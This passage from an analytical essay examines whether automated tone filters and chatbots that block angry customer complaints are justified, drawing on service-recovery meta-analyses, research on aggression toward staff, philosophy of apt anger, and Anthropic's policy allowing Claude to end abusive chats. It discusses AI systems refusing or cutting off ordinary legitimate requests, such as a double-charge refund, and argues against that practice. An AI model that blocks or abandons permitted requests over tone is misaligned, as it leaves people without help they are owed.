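For satisfaction, the pooled correlation was 0.125 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.217), which puts customers who had a good recovery about a quarter of a standard deviation above those who had no failure. For intention to buy again, it was −0.072 and not statistically significant. The results for recommending the company and for its image were also slightly negative and not significant, though they came from only six and two samples respectively. A good recovery was associated with higher satisfaction, but there was no sign that customers were keener to return.

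Even the result for satisfaction depended heavily on the setting. The effect was 0.495 in four hotel studies, 0.044 in restaurants and −0.057 in other services. De Matos and colleagues suggest that hotel guests can't easily change their plans halfway through a trip, which makes them more likely to ask for a remedy and to get one. A billing chatbot is more like the "other services", where the paradox did not appear. The effect was also larger among students than among other participants (0.184 against 0.060), although that difference was only marginally significant. Most of the individual studies were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably, which may be why their results conflicted for so long.

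De Matos and colleagues also report that earlier researchers expected the paradox to be less likely when the failure is severe, when the customer has already had a failure with the same firm, when she thinks the cause is permanent, and when she thinks the firm could have prevented it. Too few studies had measured these conditions for the meta-analysis to test them. If those researchers were right, the paradox is unlikely after a tone filter blocks a complaint, because something else has already gone wrong for the customer, the block will happen again if she writes the same way, and the company chose the filter and its threshold.

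In *Customer complaints and recovery effectiveness*, Knox and van Oest (2014) used an internet and catalogue retailer's records to follow the purchases, complaints and recoveries of 20,000 new customers over two and a half years. The studies above mostly relied on what people said they felt or intended to do. After a complaint, customers were substantially more likely to stop buying. Recovery reduced that risk but almost never eliminated it. Earlier purchases reduced the effect of a complaint for a long time, while earlier complaints made it worse for a short time.

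*Complaint Management*, the researchers' summary for the magazine of the business school BI, estimates that companies lose the most value when they refuse help to established customers who have complained before, though companies may be tempted to refuse anyone with a previous complaint. Established customers forgive a good deal, but they expect the company to deal with their problem. New customers are less forgiving and are likely to leave if a second failure soon follows the first, even if the company puts it right.

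A tone filter is likely to block both kinds of customer at a bad moment. The double-charged customer swore only after the shop ignored her first complaint, so a filter could let that complaint through and block the repeated one. If she is new to the shop, she may well see the block as its second failure.

The study covers one retailer and doesn't show what would have happened if the same customers hadn't complained. Its records also omit failures that customers didn't report. A company that used this method to estimate the value of its own complaints would likewise miss those its filter had blocked, unless it logged them.

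The marketing scholar Claes Fornell argues in *The Costs and Benefits of Addressing Customer Complaints* (American Marketing Association, 2020) that "some complaining customers are very costly and not worth keeping". He is surely right that companies can overspend on recovery. But to decide that a customer isn't worth keeping, a company needs to know what she buys and what her complaint would cost to settle, and a toxicity score includes neither. A company that charged her twice also owes her a refund whether or not she is worth keeping.

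### The three kinds of fairness

Much of the research on complaints starts from the idea that customers judge a response by whether it seems fair. Researchers separate this judgment into three parts:

- **Outcome fairness** (or distributive justice) is whether what the customer gets makes up for the failure. For a double charge, that means mainly the refund.
- **Procedural fairness** is whether the process for complaining is easy to reach, flexible and reasonably quick, and gives the customer some control.
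- **Interactional fairness** is whether the company treats her politely and honestly and tells her what is going on.

Two meta-analyses used models to estimate how much each kind of fairness affects satisfaction when the other two are held constant. *A meta-analysis of satisfaction with complaint handling in services* (Orsingher, Valentini and de Angelis, 2009) combined 60 samples from 50 papers. *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) combined 87 studies covering 28,826 people. A coefficient of 0.45 means that satisfaction rises by 0.45 standard deviations when perceived fairness of that kind rises by one standard deviation.

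| Kind of fairness | Satisfaction with how the company handled the complaint (Orsingher and colleagues) | The same (Gelbrich and Roschk) | Overall satisfaction with the company (Gelbrich and Roschk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Interactional | 0.25 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Procedural | 0.09 | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.19 |

Customers judging how a company handled one complaint cared most about what they got. When they judged the company as a whole, how they were treated mattered at least as much (0.41 versus 0.31, a difference that was not significant). The two teams disagree about the smaller effects partly because Orsingher and colleagues, in the earlier analysis, used a sample size of 3,214 in their model, while Gelbrich and Roschk used 241. The larger number made it easier for weak effects to reach significance. The teams also drew on many of the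 same studies, so their agreement about outcomes is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

Researchers disagree about whether complaint handling brings customers back. Orsingher and colleagues found that satisfaction with the handling strongly predicted whether people would recommend the company (0.53) but had no significant direct effect on whether they intended to return. Gelbrich and Roschk call it premature to conclude that complaint handling doesn't affect loyalty. In their model, fair handling raises overall satisfaction with the company, which predicts loyalty better than satisfaction with the handling does. Their reading seems better, because Orsingher and colleagues' model had no direct route from fairness to overall satisfaction. If it's right, a company can't judge its complaint handling just by asking customers to rate their last chat.

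A hard block damages all three kinds of fairness. The customer can't use the complaint process until she changes her wording or finds another channel, and she can't contest the classifier's decision. Because no one reads the complaint, she gets no refund. A stock reply about a policy violation also treats her as the offender, when in her view the shop has taken her money. Softening does much less harm because the request still reaches a human agent.

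How much each kind of fairness matters depends on what the complaint is about. Gelbrich and Roschk compared complaints about a financial loss with other complaints. For financial complaints, outcome fairness had a coefficient of 0.58 and procedural fairness 0.24, while interactional fairness had no effect. For the others, outcome fairness had a coefficient of 0.37 and interactional fairness 0.25, while procedural fairness had no effect. The comparison used only seven samples of financial complaints and six of the others, so the exact numbers could easily change. But the pattern suggests that a kinder block notice can't make up for blocking a billing complaint, because the customer needs the refund and a way to ask for it.

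In CCMC's 2020 survey, 43% of complainants who received only money or a repair were satisfied, compared with 50% of those who received only things like an apology or an explanation and 60% of those who received both kinds of remedy. Among all complainants, 27% wanted an apology and 11% got one, while 31% wanted an explanation and 7% got one. Some 12% wanted just to express their anger or tell their side of the story, and 3% felt that they had been able to. A tone filter by design removes this last remedy, which costs a company almost nothing to provide.

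Valentini, Orsingher and De Angelis (2011), in *A meta-analytic assessment of the effects of perceived justice and emotional response*, pooled 81 studies and found that procedural fairness affected satisfaction entirely through customers' emotions, while outcome fairness affected it directly. A process that shuts customers out would therefore make them less satisfied by upsetting them. In a later meta-analysis, Valentini, Orsingher and Polyakova concluded that monetary compensation was the only tool that could weaken negative emotions. A filter that requires a customer to calm down before anyone considers her refund may therefore be withholding the remedy most likely to calm her.

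### Losses beyond the sale

A complaint can also be a warning about something that will hurt other people. Suppose a patient writes to a hospital's chatbot, "Your fucking pump has given me two doses and nobody picks up the phone." Or a bank's customer writes, "Some bastard is emptying my account and you keep sending me the same useless link." Both profane messages report a danger that grows while they go unread. If the pump is faulty, other patients may have the same model. If the fraud exploits a weakness in the bank's app, other accounts are exposed too.

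In cases like these, how much a false block matters depends on how much harm a prompt reader could have prevented, how many people the fault affects, and whether anyone else will report it. The value of the customer's future purchases is almost irrelevant. A tenth blocked message about the same pump may matter little if the other nine got through, but the filter can't distinguish the tenth from the first. Even the second $240 charge could come from a billing fault that double-charged everyone who ordered that day.

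Many complainants want to prevent future problems. In the 2020 survey, 27% wanted an assurance that the problem would not happen again, and 4% got one. Another 17% wanted to raise awareness of their experience. Some of them may have wanted to embarrass the company more than to protect anyone, but a company that blocks their messages loses the information either way.

People who can't complain in private may do so in public. The share of complainants who posted about their problem on social media rose from 14% in CCMC's earlier surveys to 24% in 2025, and companies didn't answer 43% of those posts. Dissatisfied complainants in the 2020 survey told an average of 7.0 people about their experience, compared with 3.7 for satisfied ones. These figures don't measure how many people posted because a company had ignored or blocked them first. But if a filter does push a complaint into public view,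 anyone can read hostile wording that would otherwise have stayed in a private chat with a bot.

A few customers retaliate. The abstract *Extending the Hirschman Model* proposes adding retaliation, grudge-holding and avoidance to Hirschman's list of responses to dissatisfaction. In 2025, 7% of customers admitted to CCMC that they had sought revenge, more than three times the 2020 share. Customers who trusted the company are probably the most likely to feel betrayed. Consistent with this, Knox and van Oest found that established customers expect help with a repeated problem and may leave if they are refused.

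Retaliation can include threats and harassment, which a filter should stop even if an earlier false block helped to provoke them.

### Why the filter may lose the worst complaints first

The losses described so far can occur whichever complaints a filter stops. The filter could do much more damage if people with serious grievances write more angrily than people with minor ones.

In a hypothetical example, a company receives 100 complaints, 20 severe and 80 mild. Of the people with severe complaints, 70% write angrily, compared with 20% of those with mild complaints. A tone-based filter blocks half of the angry messages and none of the calm ones.

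| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Written angrily | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Blocked | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Reach staff | 13 | 72 | 85 |

The share of complaints lost is the proportion written angrily multiplied by the proportion of angry messages the filter blocks. For severe complaints that is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%, and for mild ones it is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. A manager who knew only that the filter blocked 15% of all complaints would badly underestimate the share of severe complaints lost, and those matter most.

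The filter also changes what the company believes about its service. Severe complaints make up 20% of the complaints customers sent but only 15% of those staff read, because nearly half of the blocked messages are severe. If a severe complaint involves an average of $500 and a mild one $20, the 15 blocked messages account for almost a third of the money in dispute.

Suppose things then get worse and the number of severe complaints doubles to 40. Customers now send 20% more complaints than before. Staff still see an increase, but only of about 15%, from 85 to 98.

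Making the filter less strict reduces the loss without removing the bias. If it blocked a quarter of angry messages instead of half, the company would lose 17.5% of severe complaints and 5% of mild ones, so a severe complaint would still be three and a half times as likely to be blocked as a mild one. The bias arises because people with severe complaints are more likely to write angrily. If 30% of both groups wrote angrily, the original filter would still block 15 complaints, but only three of them would be severe.

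The strength of that link in real complaints is much less certain than the arithmetic. CCMC asked people how upset they were about their most serious problem of the year, which leaves no minor problems to compare it with, and feeling upset is different from writing angrily. De Matos and colleagues cite studies in which more severe failures left customers less satisfied, which makes a link plausible, but dissatisfaction isn't anger either. This evidence is weak support for a difference as large as 70% against 20%.

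The link between anger and severity could be weaker than it seems, or even run the other way. Some people swear about a late parcel, while a patient who depends on a clinic may be too frightened of losing her care to sound angry about a serious mistake, and a fraud victim may be too ashamed. If only 20% of severe complainants wrote angrily and 70% of mild ones did, the same filter would lose 10% of severe complaints and 35% of mild ones. An operator can check by having staff grade a sample of blocked and delivered complaints for seriousness without telling them which are which.

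Dialect, as well as severity, could bias which complaints are hidden. A classifier that misclassifies African American English as hostile more often than other dialects would hide more complaints from people who speak it, even if they were no angrier than other customers. Faults that mainly affected them would then seem rarer than they were.

### How far this applies to AI systems

Nearly all the research on recovery and fairness concerns human staff in places like hotels, restaurants and shops. Gelbrich and Roschk searched the literature up to June 2009, and much of it measured how people responded to imagined scenarios. No study described here randomly assigned complaints to a tone filter, so none of the effect sizes measures the loss such a filter causes.

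Of these findings, the ones about outcomes probably transfer best to a company's support chatbot. A customer who has paid twice wants her money back whether a person or a program receives the request. Procedural fairness should transfer too, and may matter more, since a bot is often the only way to reach anyone. It is less clear whether politeness from software counts as interactional fairness the way a hotel clerk's does. Experiments with angry customers and chatbots are a better guide to that question than these meta-analyses.

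Customers may also find it easier to leave. De Matos and colleagues describe a study of online retail in which people who had experienced a service failure were unlikely to buy again even if they were satisfied with the shop's response, and they suggest that the ease of switching shops could be a reason. Someone annoyed with a general-purpose assistant can often open a competitor's in another tab.

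Complaints to such an assistant are often about its own last answer. A programmer who writes "This code is shit, it deletes the wrong file" is reporting a fault to the system that caused it. The remedy is working code, which the assistant may be able to write in its next reply, without anyone having to approve a refund or find an order number. If a filter ends the chat there, the user loses a fix that could have taken seconds, and the assistant's developer may lose the report of the fault.

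## Whether hostile tone should count against a complaint

A company that wants tone to count against a complaint can shield its employees from the hostile message, for instance by having software pass on the request without the insults, or it can refuse to deal with the complaint until the customer writes more politely. The customer whom a shop charged $240 twice loses little if the shop shields its employees from her words, but the shop keeps her money if it refuses her complaint. People can easily mistake a good reason for shielding employees for a reason to refuse the complaint, so each argument for tone filters needs testing against both.

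### Protecting the people who read the messages

Even minor aggression from customers can have a strong immediate effect on how well employees work, according to *When customers exhibit verbal aggression, employees pay cognitive costs* (Rafaeli et al., 2012), which reports four experiments. In one, people remembered less of what customers had asked for when the customers were verbally aggressive. In another, employees of a mobile phone company did worse on tests of recognition memory and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). A further experiment found that aggression lowered the quality of people's work, particularly when the aggressive customer had high status.

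*Eliminating Service Errors from Hostile Customer Encounters* (University of Maryland, 2012) describes research whose participants included students in Israel and England who handled simulated requests. Those who dealt with several aggressive customers in a row did much worse. Rellie Derfler-Rozin, one of the researchers, describes a vicious cycle in which hostility causes mistakes and the mistakes make the customer angrier. An agent who has just read "You useless piece of junk" might refund the wrong order, and the customer would have to complain again.

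Walker, van Jaarsveld and Skarlicki (2017) report in *Sticks and Stones Can Break my Bones but Words Can Also Hurt Me* that service staff tend to answer incivility with incivility. Even customers who aren't rude may be treated less civilly when they complain. *The effect of customer social status and dissatisfaction* (2019) describes a field experiment with 50 phone calls to clothing shops, in which employees were less civil to customers who expressed dissatisfaction, especially high-status ones. Removing the hostility from a message before an employee reads it could therefore help the customer as well.

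Over a longer period, the harm to employees can be more serious. *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (Glikson, Rees and colleagues, 2019) cites research linking customers' anger to lower job satisfaction, absence from work and emotional exhaustion, a main component of burnout. Queen's University's *When Customers Behave Badly* reports that employees who experience aggression from customers are likely to fear more of it, which can affect their commitment and whether they stay in the job. The effect is weaker on employees who only witness aggression, but witnessing it is much more common than being its target. These longer-term links are harder to interpret than the experiments, because exhausted employees may notice more hostility or handle customers in ways that provoke it.

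The harm that aggressive customers do to staff is a strong reason to shield staff, but little reason to refuse complaints. Rafaeli and colleagues attribute the harm to the aggression, not to the request that comes with it. If an agent reads only "Customer reports two charges of $240 for one order and wants one refunded", most of the harm should disappear and the shop can still pay the refund.

Employers can also reduce the harm without filtering anything. In one of the four experiments, people who could take another person's perspective suffered less from the aggression. Derfler-Rozin recommends that staff rehearse hostile encounters while doing the computer work that a real one would involve. She also wants employers to let staff end calls with people who are repeatedly offensive, even if their frustration is legitimate. That would cut off some customers with real grievances, but the company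 can still finish handling their complaints in writing.

Some customer hostility starts with the company. Spector reports in *Mistreatment by Customers* that negative encounters with customers often began with the employee, and recommends good service and short waits to prevent them. A company that discards angry messages loses evidence about which employees or procedures are provoking them.

### Whether angrier customers get more

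Another argument is that customers will learn to be hostile if hostility gets results. Glikson and colleagues tested whether it does. They asked 157 business students in Israel and Singapore to play a bank employee answering a written complaint about an excessive commission. The complaint had two versions with the same facts. The customer said he was angry in both, but the angrier version added exclamation marks and "How dare you!" and demanded compensation immediately.

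Students in Israel offered the angrier customer $259 on average and the milder one $132. Students in Singapore offered the angrier customer $76 and the milder one $218. Glikson and colleagues attribute the difference to power distance, the extent to which people accept inequalities of power and status as legitimate. It is low in Israel and high in Singapore.

The two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers repeated the test with 131 business students at one American university, measured each student's attitude to power, and found the same pattern. Students with low power distance found the angrier message more threatening and offered more because of it, while those with high power distance found it inappropriate and offered less. The angrier wording had almost no effect on how much damage readers thought the customer had suffered, so a greater perceived loss does not explain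 the extra money.

The last experiment most closely resembles the double charge. The researchers gave 65 service workers, most of them low in power distance, a complaint about a $30 overdraft fee and told them that customers could not harm them. With the threat reduced, the workers offered the angrier customer about a quarter less than the milder one ($20.62 versus $27.72).

Greater anger can therefore bring a customer more compensation, but this depends on who reads the complaint and whether they feel threatened. The experiments are limited evidence about real complaints because they were role-plays, the amounts people offered varied widely, and they compared anger with more anger, not with calm. Glikson and colleagues cite a negotiation study by Adam and Brett in which low and medium levels of anger won more concessions than no anger or intense anger. If complaints work the same way, a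 customer who removes all anger to get past a filter may do worse than one who is mildly angry.

Paying the $240 refund doesn't reward rudeness, because the shop owed it when the customer sent her calm first message and still owes it after her fourth. A $50 voucher that the shop offers only to customers who swear would be a reward. So would a faster route to a human agent, if customers with the same problem wait longer because they stayed polite.

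The obvious remedy is to make compensation depend less on how employees feel about a customer's tone. Participants in the first two bank experiments had a lot of discretion, because they could see that other customers had recently received anything from $200 to $1,200, but not why. A rule that every confirmed double charge gets a full refund within two days would leave much less. Glikson and colleagues recommend clear recovery policies and a workplace where employees feel protected. For high power distance cultures, they also suggest training employees not to penalise an inappropriate tone automatically, whereas a company that refuses angry complaints would make that penalty its policy.

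Someone could still defend refusal as a deterrent. If customers know that rude complaints go unanswered, more of them may write politely, and staff will have an easier time. This is the best argument for refusing complaints, because it treats the customer's loss as intended. But a deterrent works only on people who know the rule and can predict what will break it, and a customer who sees "Blocked due to policy violation" may not know which word was the problem. Losing $240 is also a large penalty for one swear word. Such penalties would fall hardest on customers with the most at stake and on speakers of dialects that the classifier misreads. The shop could instead ask the customer to be civil while it processes the refund, which would discourage rudeness with much less harm to her.

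### Venting and being helped

People often assume that angry customers need to let off steam. If that were true, a filter that stopped them would leave them angrier than before. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants to find out which activities reduce anger. "Arousal" here means physical activation, such as a faster heartbeat.

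Activities that lower arousal, such as meditation and relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average. Activities that raise arousal had an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Among these, jogging made people angrier, ball sports made them less angry, and punching or kicking things had no significant effect.

Calming activities worked when a digital device delivered them (a reduction of 0.40), but that is weak support for blocking a rant or answering it with a breathing exercise. The activities worked much less well for people the researchers had provoked, usually by insulting their work. Their reduction was only 0.22 and narrowly missed statistical significance, compared with 0.68 for people who had not been provoked. Kjærvik and Bushman write that calming was effective even after provocation, which is more than this result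 supports. The double-charged customer is closer to the provoked group, and the provocation continues for as long as the shop has her money.

The larger problem is that complaining is a different activity from venting. The arousing activities in the review included yelling, hitting a bag, smashing objects in a "rage room" and ordinary exercise, all of which a person can do without asking anyone to fix a problem. Venting succeeds if the person feels better afterwards, while a complaint succeeds if someone else does what the person asked. If the double-charged customer gets her refund, her complaint has worked even if she is still furious.

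Kjærvik and Bushman's review draws on a 1962 theory that suggests why help might calm people when venting doesn't. In that theory, an emotion combines physical arousal with the person's interpretation of what caused it. Punching a bag doesn't change a customer's interpretation, because the shop still has her money, but a refund changes the facts she is interpreting. Consistent with this, calming activities that also targeted people's thinking reduced anger by 0.73, compared with 0.34 for those that targeted only arousal. This evidence about refunds is indirect, but it agrees with research on complaints, which found that compensation can weaken negative emotions.

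A chatbot that answers every message with "I understand how frustrating this is" acknowledges the customer's anger without fixing its cause. This meta-analysis doesn't show whether that would calm her. The results do show that companies shouldn't expect shouting at a bot to be therapeutic, but that is not a reason to hide the message from staff or refuse the complaint.

### Models that may have interests

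The newest argument for limiting users is that abuse may harm the model itself. Roth's *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'* reports that when Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end chats in 2025, the company said abusive conversations made the model show "apparent distress". According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, a post by CubicleZombie (2026) on the technology site Slashdot, Anthropic reasons that there is no evidence Claude can suffer, but that the uncertainty justifies some precaution.

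This argument supports restricting the user if *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that a message harms the model in a way that matters morally, *h* is the size of that harm if it occurs, and *c* is the harm the restriction does to the user. If someone spends hours insulting a model for no purpose, stopping him does him almost no harm, so even a very small *p* might be enough.

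The double charge gives a different result, because *c* includes $240 and the effort of finding another way to complain. For a rough idea of *p*, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the researcher Kyle Fish put the probability of a model being conscious at 15% in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 15–20%. Even if *p* were 15%, the harm from one insult would have to be almost seven times the customer's loss to justify a block. The true *p* should be lower than the probability of consciousness, because a conscious model might not mind being called a piece of junk. Nobody knows how to measure *h* or compare it with money, so the comparison can't give a precise answer, but it does show that a reason for ending pointless cruelty may be far too weak to justify blocking a complaint.

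Critics think *p* is zero or near it, and they accuse those who disagree of anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to something that lacks them. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a broken toaster and mocks people who felt uneasy when a model produced the word "Ow". Goa reports that Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and Pope Leo XIV have also publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

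The critics are right that a model's words are poor evidence of distress. Models learn from human writing, in which people who get hurt say "ow", so a model could write "ow" whether or not it felt anything. The same problem affects Claude's estimate of its own consciousness. But weak evidence of suffering doesn't rule it out, and the precautionary argument requires only a small probability that a model suffers. A stronger objection is that such rules have drawbacks. CubicleZombie lists critics' concerns that the rules encourage unhealthy emotional attachments and limit what people can do with a product they have paid for.

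Commenters on the Slashdot post suggested other reasons a company might have. One thought that models trained on cruel messages could become cruel, and another that abusive chats waste computing power. Neither reason requires the model to have feelings, but they don't justify refusing a complaint. A company can leave abusive chats out of its training data, and processing a refund request isn't a waste of computing power just because it contains an insult.

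Anthropic's approach is consistent with putting users' needs first in serious cases. Its rule against cruelty exempts ordinary frustration, and Claude will not end a chat if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. The company has published no figures on how often Claude ends chats, so outsiders can't check how well it keeps to these limits. A shop that blocked the four messages about the double charge on model welfare grounds would go much further than Anthropic, which popularised the practice.

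### Anger that fits the wrong

The arguments so far are about the effects of hostile tone. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that effects are only part of what matters. She begins with a 1965 Cambridge debate about racism in America between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley conceded that Black Americans had suffered terrible wrongs but argued that dwelling on them angrily would only make things worse. Srinivasan calls this kind of reasoning the counterproductivity critique.

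Srinivasan replies that anger can be apt, or a fitting response to what happened, even when it does the angry person no good. In her example, an unfaithful lover says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". He may be right about the consequences, but he has changed the subject from what he did to how his partner should manage him. Srinivasan compares apt anger to appreciating beauty, which has value beyond knowing that something is beautiful. Expressing anger is also a way to call on other people to recognise the wrong.

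She names several conditions for apt anger, though she doesn't offer a complete definition. The anger must be about a real wrong, not just something the person dislikes. The person must know about the wrong, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it.

The double-charged customer easily meets most of these conditions. She knows about the second charge from her statement, and every message she sends is about it. One swear word is hardly out of proportion to $240 and several ignored messages. Srinivasan's example of disproportionate anger is a lifelong fury over a friend's lie about liking a meal. It is less clear that the shop wronged her. The billing fault might be an innocent mistake at first, but it becomes harder to excuse once the shop knows about the second charge and keeps the money.

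Suppose instead that the second charge was a temporary hold that the bank would release the next day. Srinivasan thinks that anger based on a reasonable mistake is excused but not apt. The customer would still need an answer, because only an explanation of the hold could show her that she was mistaken.

Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, rejects Srinivasan's condition that a person's own reason for being angry must match the fact that justifies her anger. The disagreement could matter if the customer believed that the shop had charged her twice on purpose, when it had just been careless. Her anger might then not be apt on Srinivasan's account but could still be apt if Fakhoury is right, though the shop owes her the same refund either way.

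This creates a practical problem for any filter meant to allow only justified anger. Bertram points out in *Haters gonna hate* (2019) that calling anger apt depends on an independent account of what counts as a moral violation. For a billing complaint, someone also has to check whether the violation happened. Nobody can tell from "This is bullshit" whether the shop charged the customer twice. The company has to investigate the complaint before it can judge whether the anger is apt, so it can't sensibly make aptness a condition for investigating.

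Srinivasan's second main idea is affective injustice, the injustice of having to choose between an apt emotional response to one's situation and improving that situation. Most of her examples involve oppression, which is more serious than a billing dispute, but a tone filter creates a small version of the same choice. The customer has to choose between expressing her anger at the shop that wronged her and writing in whatever way will get her money back.

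Advice to stay calm may be sensible for an angry person. Srinivasan objects that such advice treats the bad consequences of anger as fixed, when other people's responses create much of the harm. This objection applies unusually well to tone filters, because the company chose the classifier and the threshold. It can't fairly tell a customer that swearing is counterproductive when its own choices made swearing counterproductive.

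A defender of filters could answer that customers may feel as angry as they like, provided they don't write angrily. Srinivasan rejects a similar reply, arguing that for many people, raising their voice or grimacing is part of being angry, and that they could separate the feeling from the behaviour only after long retraining. Her argument is weaker for written complaints, because someone typing to a chatbot can delete a word before sending it. It is reasonable to expect more control in writing, though less from someone who is frightened, rushed or writing in a second language.

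Apt anger doesn't excuse everything. Srinivasan treats violence as a separate case because it is wrong in itself, not merely because it has bad results. By the same reasoning, the shop could act on a threat against a billing agent even if the customer's anger about the double charge was entirely apt. In Srinivasan and Law's interview, also called *The Aptness of Anger* (2025), she stresses that some anger isn't apt, and that some is a response to real hardship but aimed at the wrong people. An agent who had nothing to do with the second charge can be one of those people.

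### Credibility and tone policing

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes another way of wronging someone who complains, which she calls testimonial injustice. It occurs when a speaker tells a listener something and the listener believes her less than he should because of a prejudice about people like her.

A simple tone filter doesn't quite fit Fricker's description. When it blocks "This is bullshit. You charged me $240 twice", nobody has doubted the customer's word, because nobody has considered it. The filter also reacts to her wording, not directly to who she is. The fit is closer if the classifier scores one group's ordinary speech as hostile, or if staff treat a flagged customer as less likely to be honest. An agent who sees swearing from a Black customer as a sign of bad character, but excuses it in a white customer, would clearly fit.

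Credibility also matters less for a double charge than for many other complaints, because the shop can check its payment records instead of trusting the customer. If she complains that a delivery driver made a racist remark at her door, her word may be the only evidence. Discounting it because she sounds furious would be much more damaging, and a person who has just experienced racism has good reason to sound furious.

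Tone policing means responding to a complaint by criticising how the person made it, which shifts attention away from the grievance. Srinivasan doesn't use the term in her 2018 paper, but she explains why the move can be insulting. Someone who asks why a person is angry may want to know the person's reasons or a cause, such as a bad temper. Bigots who call an angry woman "shrill" or an angry Black man a "thug" attribute the anger to the person's character, which lets them ignore whether it is justified. In *Political Anger*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Cherry (2022) urges people to take seriously the burdens they impose when they tell others to moderate their anger.

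The case against tone policing depends on three assumptions. The first is that the wording of a complaint is a poor guide to whether it is true. This holds for the double charge, since all four messages describe the same two payments. The second is that whoever may be responsible for a wrong shouldn't be able to set conditions on hearing about it. This holds for the shop, which controls the filter and has an interest in not paying. The third is that demands for calm are harder on people whose anger others tend to see as threatening. The evidence on dialect supports this for some classifiers but doesn't show that every filter has the problem.

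A company can criticise a customer's tone without avoiding her complaint. If the shop refunds the $240 and then asks the customer not to insult its staff, it has answered her grievance and can fairly raise the insult. The agent didn't charge her twice, and the shop's mistake doesn't entitle her to degrade him. The shop should refund the customer and protect the agent, and in most cases it can do both.

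### When only software reads the message

The argument about protecting staff is much weaker if no employee sees the message. A chatbot doesn't become exhausted, fear the next customer or take sick leave. Models may answer rude prompts slightly less accurately, but that is a reason to give the model a cleaner version of the request, not to reject it. Derfler-Rozin wants staff to be able to end the conversation because a person needs a way out. A chatbot would need one only if the model-welfare argument is right.

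Part of the argument about protecting staff still holds, because messages to chatbots often reach people later. An agent may take over the chat, or an employee may read transcripts for quality checks. The company can protect both by removing insults from the version they see and letting them open the original if they need it. Blocking the message on arrival would also protect them, but then nobody would deal with the complaint. Customers who get used to swearing at software might also become ruder to staff, though none of these studies tested that.

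Threats are different because they can endanger people who never read them. If a customer tells a chatbot she will come to the shop and hurt the cashier, the company needs to alert someone. A filter that discarded the message would leave the cashier less safe.

Even then, the shop can usually ban her from the premises, report the threat to the police and refuse to let her speak to any employee, and still return $240 to her card. The case for refusing a remedy is much stronger when the remedy itself would put someone in danger. If she had complained about a broken boiler and threatened the repair engineer, the company would be right not to send him to her home. It could still refund her, or pay another firm to do the repair after warning that firm about the threat.

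## Writing a rule that separates abuse from justified anger

A rule about hostile messages has to work for people who disagree about manners, and usually for software too. It also has to cover messages that contain both an insult and a valid complaint, as when the double-charged customer calls the chatbot a "useless piece of junk" and asks for her $240. Anthropic recently faced a version of this problem when it tried to forbid cruelty to its models without forbidding people to get annoyed with them.

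### The wording of Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October, mostly clarifies existing rules, but it also bans users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The ban took effect on 12 November.

"Sustained" excludes a single outburst, but Anthropic doesn't say how many messages or how much time would count. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) points out that the announcement sets no precise threshold.

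"Needless" is harder to apply. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the ban covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". "Purpose" could refer to the purpose of the conversation or of the insult. The double-charged customer's conversation has an obvious purpose, but calling the chatbot junk doesn't speed up her refund, so a strict reviewer could call the insult needless.

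Anthropic's exceptions support the more lenient reading. In the passage The A.V. Club quotes, the company excludes "common versions of user frustration", pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. Frustrated users often insult a chatbot without expecting to achieve anything, so the exception would cover little if each insult needed its own purpose. The word "common" still leaves some doubt about whether the exception applies to a user whose frustration is unusually intense or lasts for hours.

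The phrase "toward our models" limits the clause to behaviour aimed at the models. "This is bullshit" is a remark about the second charge, so it falls outside the clause however often the customer repeats it. The same part of the policy gives people more protection than models, because it forbids using Anthropic's products to humiliate, bully or harass individuals, whether or not the behaviour is sustained or needless.

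One weakness of Anthropic's policy is that the exceptions for frustration and testing appear in the announcement, not below the clause on cruelty. Elsewhere the policy lists exceptions directly below the prohibitions they modify, as it does for authorised security research. A moderator who had only the clause, or a language model that received it as an instruction, would have to guess that ordinary frustration is allowed. A shop that borrows the wording should include the exceptions in the rule.

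### How Anthropic enforces it

Anthropic's main response is to end the chat, which applies on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Tech Times UK. The clause on cruelty doesn't mention bans, but a general enforcement clause covers every prohibition in the policy. It lets Anthropic warn users it suspects of a violation, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, so the policy would allow a ban for cruelty. The company hasn't confirmed whether it would ban repeat offenders, according to Tech Times UK, which cites The Verge.

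The difference matters to anyone with an unresolved problem. Someone whose chat has ended can open another immediately, but if Anthropic has terminated their access, they can't simply open a new account, because the policy forbids getting round a ban that way. Anthropic can also act on suspicion alone. That may be sensible when it suspects someone of building a weapon, but it would be a low standard of proof for imposing such a serious penalty on a rude customer.

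The policy's statement that running into one of Anthropic's real-time blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation" is also worth copying. Infor's sample reply, "Blocked due to policy violation", instead attributes the block to a violation.

The chat-ending feature is part of Anthropic's own apps, so a shop that builds its chatbot on Claude still has to decide when the chatbot may stop answering someone.

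### Where the rule came from

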